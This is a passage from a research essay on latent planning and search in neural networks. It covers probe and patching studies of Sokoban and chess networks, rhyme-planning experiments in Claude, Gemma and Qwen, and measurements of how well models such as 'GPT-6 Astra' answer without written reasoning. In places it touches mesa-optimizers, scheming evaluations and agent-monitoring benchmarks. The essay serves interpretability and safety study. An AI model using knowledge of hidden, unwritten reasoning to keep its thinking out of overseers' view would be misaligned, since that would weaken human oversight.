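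A follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), traced how the network builds its plans. The network's state contains grids, called channels, each associated with a direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Learned weights extend the paths marked by these values, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network puts negative values at obstacles, and these spread back along a blocked path and suppress it.

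It is unclear whether this amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't choose among several plans by their predicted outcomes, because they couldn't find a stored value for each plan. Their later slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe directions that inhibit one another until one wins. When the researchers removed the connections behind this competition, the network could no longer select a plan. They call this "sort of a value function" and present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. But the competition counts as search only if a direction wins because of where it leads.

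### What probes and patches can show

A probe shows that activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. In the Sokoban network, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict which way the agent would leave each square and another to predict which way the boxes would. They then edited the activations to change each prediction and counted how often the behaviour changed to match.

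| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Behaviour changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's direction | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| The boxes' direction | 86.4 | 49.3% |

The agent's route is fairly easy to decode from the network, but editing it has little effect. The network seems to choose routes for the boxes and derive the agent's steps from them.

Patching and editing show that the network uses a piece of information, but they can miss information spread over many places. Cruz's probes detected the opponent's replies in Leela, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies are too obvious, or because removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse.

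Neither method shows by itself that a network compares alternatives by their results. A network could represent the rook on h4 because it has computed where the sacrifice leads, or because similar sacrifices in training usually ended that way. A more decisive test would change only the network's estimate of one line's final position and check whether its choice of move changes. That requires finding the estimate, and the attempt to do so in the Sokoban network failed.

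Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say it allows no immediate conclusions about language models. Leela uses all its layers for one game and receives the current board as input. A language model that reads a game record must first work out the board from the list of moves, and no position in its input can attend to later ones.

Leela's training targets also contain more information than a game record. For each position, they give the share of the search's visits that went to each move, while a record gives only the move played. Ruoss and colleagues compared a similar pair of targets using small networks. A network trained on Stockfish's value for every legal move solved 83.3% of the puzzles, while one trained only to name Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Part of the gap arose because the values provide more training examples, but with equal numbers of examples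 the second network was still about 250 Elo points weaker. Game records in ordinary text are even weaker training material, since most of their moves come from people who play far worse than Stockfish.

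## Planning ahead inside language models

The chess and Sokoban networks learned from games, where looking ahead directly improves play. A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, so it might never compute anything about the words after the next one. Looking further ahead would help with some text, though. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to end on the right sound, and the earlier words have to lead there sensibly.

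Researchers use "planning" for several different things a model might do here, so we can ask of each finding whether it shows:

- a target: before the model writes a word, its activations represent that word or a property of it, such as its rhyme, and changing the representation changes both the word and the words that lead up to it
- a comparison: the model represents at least two possible targets and picks one by what each would lead to
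- a search: the model works out several future steps for more than one candidate, each step depending on the one before, and only then writes the first

A woman who walks to the station by habit has a target. She is comparing if she weighs a 7-minute route by the church against a 10-minute route by the market, and searching if she has to add up the legs of each route to get those times.

The definition of a target follows Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They call the effect on the later word forward planning and the effect on the words before it backward planning. They also explain why decoding a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

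### Work stored at earlier positions

When a transformer processes a token, every layer stores keys and values that all later positions can read. Suppose a 62-layer model works out a rhyme at the line break and finishes by layer 30. At every word of the next line, the model can read the rhyme at layer 31 without working it out again. Other positions may hold the topic or the grammar of the sentence so far, so the model can reuse a lot of earlier computation for each new token.

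Storing the rhyme doesn't lengthen the chain of steps. The path from the rhyme word through the line break to the next word takes 30 layers before the handover and 32 after it, which uses all 62. Eight words later, the stored rhyme is still at the same layer, so the model can't return it to the first layer and work on it for another 62.

Training can encourage a model to prepare material because the computation at one position affects the loss at later ones. For the weights θ as position *i* uses them, the gradient is

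∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all later positions *j*

where ℓᵢ is the loss at position *i*. The first term improves the prediction of the next token and the sum improves later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models without the sum, which they call myopic training. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, it must compute some things specifically for later tokens (pre-caching). If the two do about equally well, later tokens can get by on by-products of predicting the present one (breadcrumbs).

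The first experiment used a task that needs pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer model received a random number *x* and a switch. It had to output *x* when the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers when it was on. The sum is easy to compute if each position has already stored its own sine, but very hard if one layer has to compute ten sines at once. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model still stored the sines when the switch was on only 1% of the time, although about 90% of them were never needed.

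On natural text, the difference between ordinary and myopic training was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could read only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier words. The texts were only 64 tokens long, which left the model little later text to prepare for. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

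*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. Features that training developed for the next token contributed more to predictions up to five tokens further ahead than features developed for later positions.

A stored sine is an intermediate result that later positions can use. It isn't a target, because the model isn't steering its output towards it.

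### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence for a target comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

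To find out when Haiku settled on "rabbit", the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's feedforward layers with 30 million features, units that each respond to few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning, such as a particular word. They traced which features led to the last word, then strengthened or weakened those features in Haiku itself.

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and inserted a feature for "green", "green" became a likely ending. This edit worked only at the line break.

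The target also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the line no longer contained a comparison.

In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end in that word 70% of the time. One "rabbit" insertion produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the feature seems to stand for the animal as well as the word.

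These experiments are good evidence that Haiku can hold a target and write towards it, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their features missed some plans or because Haiku doesn't always make one. They also describe their case studies as a biased sample of successes, since their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

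### The same question in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler edit that works on many models. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they computed

edit = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the edit it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

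Maar and colleagues found that editing the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and conclude that implicit planning is universal. But this edit is weak evidence of preparation, because it has much the same effect as replacing "wing" with "light" in the prompt. A model that looks up the sound only when it reaches the end of the second line would also respond to it. An edit at the line break is a better test, because the rhyme matters there only if the model has already carried it forward. That edit had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

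Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions directly in 14 open models. They copied activations from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the new word. Here are four of the models, with the activations replaced at every layer:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
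|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme to the line break around layer 30 of 62, mainly through five attention heads. The other models keep using the original rhyme word as they generate text. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was large, and Ma and Rui found it again when they repeated the test with edits like those of Maar and colleagues.

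In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, but replacing it there had almost no effect on what the models wrote. From probes alone, researchers would have concluded that these models prepare the rhyme at the line break.

A model that keeps attending to the rhyme word could still choose its other words to suit the rhyme. To test this, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and had the models predict it without the first line. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model should produce "trick" more often than chance if the line's earlier words were chosen to suit that rhyme. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

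Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. The edit also changed the words in between, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had. The models usually retrieved the rhyme sound late. Near the end of the second line, they activated features for the approaching line ending, then attended back to the end of the first line to get the sound.

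These two results may be compatible. Maar and colleagues tested for any effect above chance and edited the whole activation, while Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter criterion and edited only the rhyme features that an automatic rule could find. A small influence on the earlier words could therefore show up in the first study but not in the second.

Gemma-2-2B, a small model, seems not to plan its rhymes. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the carrot line, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The line rhymes and makes some sense, so a successful couplet is not evidence of a plan.

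### Articles, code and ordinary prose

Targets also appear over much shorter distances. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" instead of "a". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 14B got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Features for the upcoming noun were active before the article. Removing them made the larger models worse at "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' mistakes.

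The features for "accountant" raise the score of "an" partly through separate features for choosing an article, and not only directly, as part of a familiar phrase. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the noun features while holding all other features fixed, and the effect mostly disappeared. Here the model's target is one token beyond the next, and it reasons back one step from that target to choose the article.

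Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. They counted a feature as a plan if it pointed to a later token and if suppressing it removed that token and changed both the next token and the tokens in between. By this standard, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The other 36 fit neither category, often because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

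In one of the 13 cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second value, which Python writes as `x[1]`. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the "1" itself, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. But the instructions asked for the second value, so the feature may represent that requirement rather than a planned token.

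Eight tokens is also about the distance from the line break to the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets. In ordinary text, their probes could predict the next few tokens to some degree, but eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

Broader properties of a text may be predictable further ahead. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes can predict aspects of a whole response's structure and content before the model writes it, and do so better in larger models of the same family. Hanna and Ameisen object that such evidence is only observational. For example, a probe could predict a list because the prompt asks for one, even if the model hasn't planned it.

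### Rival candidates

Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active together, and suppressing one led the model to use the other word. So it represented two candidates, which is half of what comparing them requires. Nainani and colleagues found something similar in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been instruction-tuned. When asked for a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the model had one plan that led to the right formula and another that led to a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula by default, but wrote the right one when the researchers suppressed the wrong plan.

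In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to look for rival continuations in a model's activations. They compressed blocks of activations into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes from before an answer shared with those from possible continuations. The models kept information about correct continuations that they didn't go on to write. The shared information was concentrated near the next token in tasks with local grammar rules and extended to later tokens in tasks that required looking further ahead.

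But a model can have two words active together without comparing where they lead. It may choose "rabbit" because the word rhymes with "grab it" and fits the carrot, just as every language model scores many possible next tokens and favours the highest. In the formula example, the model chose the wrong plan, which at least shows that it had no reliable check on the results. As with Leela, the decisive test would be to change only the model's estimate of where one candidate leads, but none of these studies identified such an estimate.

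### How close this comes to search

Haiku's couplet involves a chain of dependent steps, from "grab it" to a sound, then to "rabbit", then to the idea of a comparison, and then to "like". These steps fit easily into the layers of one forward pass. But they form a single sequence, and the experiments don't show the model trying a continuation and dropping it because of how it turned out.

A search over couplets would have to draft a line for each candidate ending and judge the drafts. Drafting an eight-token line one token at a time would take eight passes, so it can't happen in the single pass between two tokens. The model could still judge a rough sketch of each line, or it could rely on a learned sense of which endings work, which is an amortized heuristic.

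The findings are evidence that some language models represent targets in some tasks, and rival candidates in a few cases, but not that they search. The experiments used small and medium-sized models. In the Qwen-3 family, both forward and backward planning increased with model size, so current frontier models may plan further ahead than any model tested.

A model can form a target without instruction tuning. The base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B also responded to edits at the line break, so training on text can produce this ability. Later training seems to improve it, since the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the tasks in which the tuned version improvised but only 7 of the 13 in which the tuned version planned.

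Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways to lower their loss. They also point to teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed for the failures on star graphs. If a model in training fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a", its loss is slightly higher on that one token, but the training text still supplies "an", which makes the noun easy to predict. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this help, because the model has to continue from whatever article it wrote.

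## How well language models answer without writing their reasoning

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the strongest commercial models, but they can prevent a model from writing out its reasoning and check whether it still answers correctly. If it does, and it hadn't memorized the answer, it must have computed the answer inside the network.

### Asking for the answer at once

In these tests, the experimenter tells the model to give only the answer, turns off its reasoning mode, and limits how many tokens it can write. The experimenter then asks the same questions with written reasoning allowed, which shows how much the restriction lowers accuracy.

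A model may answer correctly without reasoning, either because it saw the question in training or because it is repeating an association between two names that often occur together.

Commercial models may also reason without showing it to the user, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns this off. When Ryan Greenblatt tested it in January 2026, he wrote the beginning of its reply himself, capped the reply at 20 tokens, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He still put the chance that something like undisclosed reasoning had significantly inflated its scores at slightly under 10%.

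The answer can also contain reasoning, because each of its tokens takes another forward pass. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an actress was born might reply "1984, United States", which includes the intermediate step. An answer that is a computer program can include many more such steps, so one-word answers best test whether a model can answer without writing its reasoning.

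Failures can also be misleading. Developers train current models to reason before they answer, so a model may do badly partly because answering immediately is unusual for it.

### What direct answers cost small models

In August 2026, Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models, Qwen-2.5 7B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the mathematics problems in GSM8K and MATH. It added at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge.

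On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, written reasoning raised the larger Qwen model's score by 23.2 points and Llama's by 9.1, but lowered the smaller Qwen model's by 28.7. Kurtulush has no explanation for that drop. The "direct" condition allowed 256 tokens of code, so the test compared writing code immediately with explaining first.

Direct answers to math problems were less accurate when the problems needed more steps. The larger Qwen model solved 54% of the one-step GSM8K problems, 18% of those with four to six steps, and 7% of the few with seven or more. When it wrote out its reasoning, it solved more than 91% in every group. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the advantage of written reasoning, because the advantage remained at 60 to 65 percentage points in all three models when the problems had new names and numbers.

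We would expect this if the models ran out of serial depth, but problems with more steps also contain more numbers to keep track of. Written reasoning gives a model both more total computation and a longer chain of sequential steps, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Composing two facts

Two-hop questions are a simpler test of chained reasoning. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to recall the performer, John Lennon, and then recall Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono. This is function composition, as in the question about Anna's mother's teacher, except that the facts are in the model's weights instead of the prompt.

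Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorized answers by inventing the facts. They taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, who was married to whom in 693 fictional couples and where each spouse was born. For 450 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. The models learned these facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they answered immediately.

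One possible reason is the order in which a network stores its facts. A forward pass goes through the layers once, so if Russ's marriage is stored in layer 20 and his wife's birthplace in layer 10, the model identifies his wife too late to look up her birthplace. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the model would miss about half the questions for this reason. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces. The model still failed, so the order of the facts can't be the whole explanation.

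The same model succeeded when it already knew one of the facts. After learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, about 20% of its immediate answers were correct. It knew the real-world fact about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in about 30% of the cases where it had both facts. No training document could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so this is strong evidence of two-hop reasoning.

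The models also did better than chance when two new facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning teaches a network to represent a name as something to output, and that this form is unsuitable for looking up the next fact. But they can't explain why one familiar fact is enough to overcome the problem.

When questions use real facts, models may again be able to take shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of the 4.8 billion documents they checked. They also excluded questions that a model could answer without being given the starting point, and replies that gave the intermediate step.

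One study tested models on questions that require combining two facts, and scored each of the 41 models only on questions where it knew both. Without written reasoning, the best models got more than 80% right when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Scores were about three times as high on average on a similar set of questions that lacked the study's precautions. GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 7.6% when it didn't.

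The gap between countries and years suggests that models don't have one general procedure for chaining facts. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text presents facts about countries together, or already combined, more often than it does facts about years.

### From two hops to five

Those models date from 2024, and later ones do better. In one of Greenblatt's three-hop questions, the model had to recall Alexander Pushkin's age at death, find the US state with that number in the order of joining the union, and name its state flower. Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

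| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from prompts with filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question. Without the filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. All the models were at or near chance on four hops.

Adding a step that depends on an earlier result lowers accuracy much more than adding a fact to retrieve in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when adding two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. It was right 36% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled a similar sum. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7% between the same two tasks.

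Models chain facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop and repeated the problem, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. But it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to recall the facts. Recall may be harder because a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it, whereas attention can read a fact in the prompt at any layer.

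In September 2026, an informal experiment compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's international airport is named after the inventor, and some versions of the question described Belgrade indirectly.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Dependent steps | Astra | Sol |
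|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Memorization is unlikely because the experimenter made up many of the questions. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Each percentage comes from only 20 or 50 attempts at a single question. The six-step result is weak evidence, since most surnames have four to ten letters and a guess would be right fairly often. But the overall improvement over Sol is large. Astra's reported looping may contribute by giving the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers.

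Both models failed every time on a short coded message, even though the prompt included a solved example. To solve it, a model had to work out the rule from the example, which might seem to fit several rules, and then apply it. The questions about Belgrade specify every step, so they test chaining but not search.

### A time horizon for immediate answers

A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 post, estimates this for Astra without chain of thought. The researchers used 37 benchmarks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*, 31 of which have single-token answers. They told Astra to output the answer as its first token, and it produced essentially no reasoning tokens.

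They then fitted a curve that relates the success rate *p* to the human time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *s* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For the 31 short-answer benchmarks, *h* came out at 2.5 hours and *s* at 0.276. That makes the curve almost flat. It falls from 80% for tasks of one minute to 50% at 2.5 hours, and reaches 20% only at about 380 hours. The fit was this poor mainly because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving little sign of where its success would end. The 95% confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite.

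To get a more useful estimate, the researchers added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. They mention that the UK government's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

A commenter objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict these zeros. By the formula above, Astra should succeed on 52% of two-hour tasks and 27% of 96-hour tasks, so the researchers needed other evidence for assuming zero. The commenter would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes.

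The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model scores nearly perfectly on so many tasks. Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so there must be longer ones on which it would fail completely, and a suite could reasonably have included a few. They varied the number and length of the invented benchmarks, and the median estimate stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. They admitted the approach was not very principled.

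Their reply shows that some long tasks would probably get a score of zero, but not that every task in a fair selection of long tasks would. The choice of tasks can therefore affect the estimate as much as the model's ability does. When each benchmark is fitted separately, the median horizons for those that gave usable results range from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a test of monitoring an AI agent's actions.

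Astra still seems to be well ahead of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model with an estimated horizon of 3 minutes, although the interval for that estimate runs from under a minute to about an hour. *Think Fast* had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

### Why minutes don't convert into steps

People do most things one after another, including work that a network can do in parallel, so a horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean that Astra can reproduce any half hour of human thought in one forward pass.

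A person who spends three seconds checking each of 1,000 numbers for an error takes 50 minutes. A wide enough network can check them all at once and then combine the results in pairs over ten rounds, so the task has a serial depth of 11 steps. Following a chain of 20 clues at three seconds each takes the person only one minute, but that task has a serial depth of 20 steps if there is no shortcut.

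A person needs about two hours to read 30,000 words, whereas a transformer processes them all in parallel. A long time horizon for reviewing an agent's actions may therefore reflect fast reading more than long reasoning. The model may also have memorized a result that a chemist might spend ten minutes deriving.

By contrast, someone who knew all the facts could probably answer the hardest question about Belgrade within two minutes, yet Astra usually got it wrong. If the time a person needs measured the number of serial steps, a model with a 30-minute horizon would answer these questions easily.

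### Search puzzles compared with other tasks

The individual benchmarks tell us more about search than the combined horizon does. Here are some of the scores for immediate answers:

| Benchmark | What it mainly requires | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Search or pattern recognition | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | Search | 37% | 70% |
| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | Search or long deduction | 3% | 35% |
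| Sudoku | Search or long deduction | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | Search or long deduction | 3% | 15% |
| N-hop lookup | A chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | Calculation and known methods | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | Knowledge and some reasoning | 64% | 89% |

Astra completed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. Each point in such a chain has only one correct next step, so the model never has to choose between candidates. Sudoku and KenKen require a model to keep track of many cells that constrain one another, and Astra still gets most of these puzzles wrong.

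Serial depth alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because a network that can follow ten links has enough depth for several rounds of deduction. Width is plausibly another limit, since a model that tries several values in several cells has to keep track of each resulting grid separately. But many sudokus can be solved by deduction alone, and the deductions may form chains much longer than ten. The scores don't show which limit Astra reaches first.

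Astra's chess improved far more than its sudoku. This is easier to explain by better learned judgment in chess, perhaps combined with a few moves of look-ahead, than by a general search procedure, which we might expect to help with both. Chess rewards familiarity with typical positions, and the internet contains an enormous number of annotated games and solved puzzles. In sudoku, remembering other grids hardly helps with a new one.

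Astra could have reached 78% through such a mixture, which Leela's network also seems to use, or through pattern recognition alone. Puzzles from games with shuffled starting positions would be a better test, because familiar patterns would help less.

The Tower of London result is better evidence for planning, since a solver must work out how each move changes the moves available next. But such small puzzles have few possible states, so a network could also memorize many of the solutions. GPT-5.4 managed only a few steps on star graphs, which leave nothing to memorize.

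Comparisons between benchmarks are also rough because the puzzles differ in difficulty and in how often a guess succeeds. The two models had different prompts and settings too. GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times, while Astra answered each once, with a system prompt designed to suppress reasoning. These differences may explain some of the gap between the models' scores, but probably not gaps of 40 points or more.

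### Extra positions without extra text

Filler tokens, like the padding tokens in the theoretical results, give a model more positions to compute on without letting it write down any reasoning. The prompt contains the question followed by filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and the model must then answer immediately. The filler has to come after the question because earlier positions can't attend to later text.

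*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than without them on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. But Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

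A reader wondered whether the filler merely signalled to the model that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then tested one prompt without the text explaining the filler and another that called the numbers distractors. The scores were 50.4% and 51.1%, almost the same as before. This makes it less likely that the wording caused the gain, but doesn't prove that the model computes on the extra positions.

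Astra gained more, as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports for the same kind of mathematics:

| Filler tokens | Gain over a baseline of 77.1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 9.5 points |
| 500 | 12.4 points |
| 1,000 | 11.6 points |

Filler tokens add parallel computation but no layers, so these gains suggest that some of Astra's failures on immediate answers come from too little parallel working space. The gains level off by about 500 filler tokens and vary by task. The GPQA Diamond score rose by at most 3.7 points, and the score on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming fell by 14.2 points with ten filler tokens.

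Filler also helped Gemini 3 Pro with two- and three-hop questions, where extra width has no obvious use. The model may retrieve the same fact at many positions, so a failure at one matters less. Repeating a question may also help because the network can use the whole question while it processes the second copy.

Search puzzles would test more directly whether models use the extra positions to evaluate candidates, but the filler experiments on Astra didn't include chess, sudoku or KenKen.

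## Predicting written reasoning and predicting a hidden reasoner

In tests of immediate answers, the experimenter stops the model from writing out its reasoning. Training text often puts the model in the same position, because the author reasoned through a problem and left the steps out. When the author wrote down every step, the model only has to get from one step to the next. The model is predicting someone who reasons in both cases, but it needs much more computation between two tokens when the steps are missing.

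We can write the difference as a sum. Let *z* stand for the thoughts an author had but didn't write down:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(*z* | text) · P(next word | text, *z*), summed over possible thoughts *z*

When a text omits the author's reasoning, the ideal predictor averages over all the lines of thought the author might have followed, whereas little is left to average over if the reasoning is written out. No forward pass could compute the full average for an hour of thinking. A network can approximate it by following a few likely lines of thought, or it can learn a heuristic that predicts the next word directly from the text.

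### One chess move, printed two ways

Suppose White has a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind pawns on g7 and h7, and Black has a rook on e8. White wins by moving the queen to g8, next to the king. The king can't take the queen because the knight protects it, so the rook has to. The rook now blocks the king's last free square, and the knight gives checkmate from f7.

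A game record prints this as "Qg8+ Rxg8 Nf7#". Before the first of these moves, a model that predicts by calculation has to

- work out where the pieces are from all the earlier moves
- consider the queen move, although it appears to lose the queen
- compute the rook's capture and the knight's reply
- estimate whether this particular player would find the idea

The other two moves are much easier to predict, because the rook's capture is the only legal reply and the knight's move is a mate in one. As with the star graphs, nearly all the difficulty is in the first token.

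An annotator might instead write out the reasoning before giving the move:

| What the annotator writes next | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| "The knight can give check on f7," | That this check is worth looking at |
| "but then the king slips out to g8." | The king's one free square |
| "With a black rook on g8, it would be mate." | What would have to change for the check to work |
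| "The queen can force that by checking on g8:" | A move that brings about the change |
| "the knight protects her, so only the rook can take." | Which captures are legal |
| "White plays Qg8+." | Nothing new, since the text has already named the move |

Predicting any row takes at most a step or two beyond what is already on the page. The remark about a rook on g8 is the hardest to predict, because nothing in the previous sentence forces the annotator to think of it.

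This combination is centuries old and well known, so a model could predict "Qg8+" from familiarity alone. It is also short enough for the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. But if a player finds a move after 20 minutes in an unfamiliar position, the model can't rely on familiarity, and the line may be too long for one forward pass. If the player had written out the analysis, each step could still be as short as those in the table.

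### Texts that hide how their authors made them

Mathematicians often print a proof in a different order from the one in which they found it. A textbook proof that *x*² approaches 9 as *x* approaches 3 may begin, "Given ε, let δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/7." The 7 comes from a calculation further down the page:

|*x*² − 9| = |*x* − 3| · |*x* + 3| < 7 · |*x* − 3| whenever *x* is within 1 of 3

The author did this calculation first and then put its result in the opening line. To predict the 7, a model must do the calculation ahead of time or remember the proof. This calculation is short, but the opening definition in a research paper may have taken months to work out.

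Essays hide revision in a similar way. A writer who promises "four objections" in the introduction may have added the number after writing all four.

In strategic messages, the writer leaves out the reasoning on purpose. A buyer who could pay £260,000 for a house and suspects that the seller has no other offers might write, "I'm afraid £235,000 is the most we can manage." To predict that figure well, a model would need to estimate the buyer's real limit and what the buyer believes about the seller. The training text might include worked solutions that resemble a mathematician's scratch work, but negotiators have good reason never to publish their reasoning.

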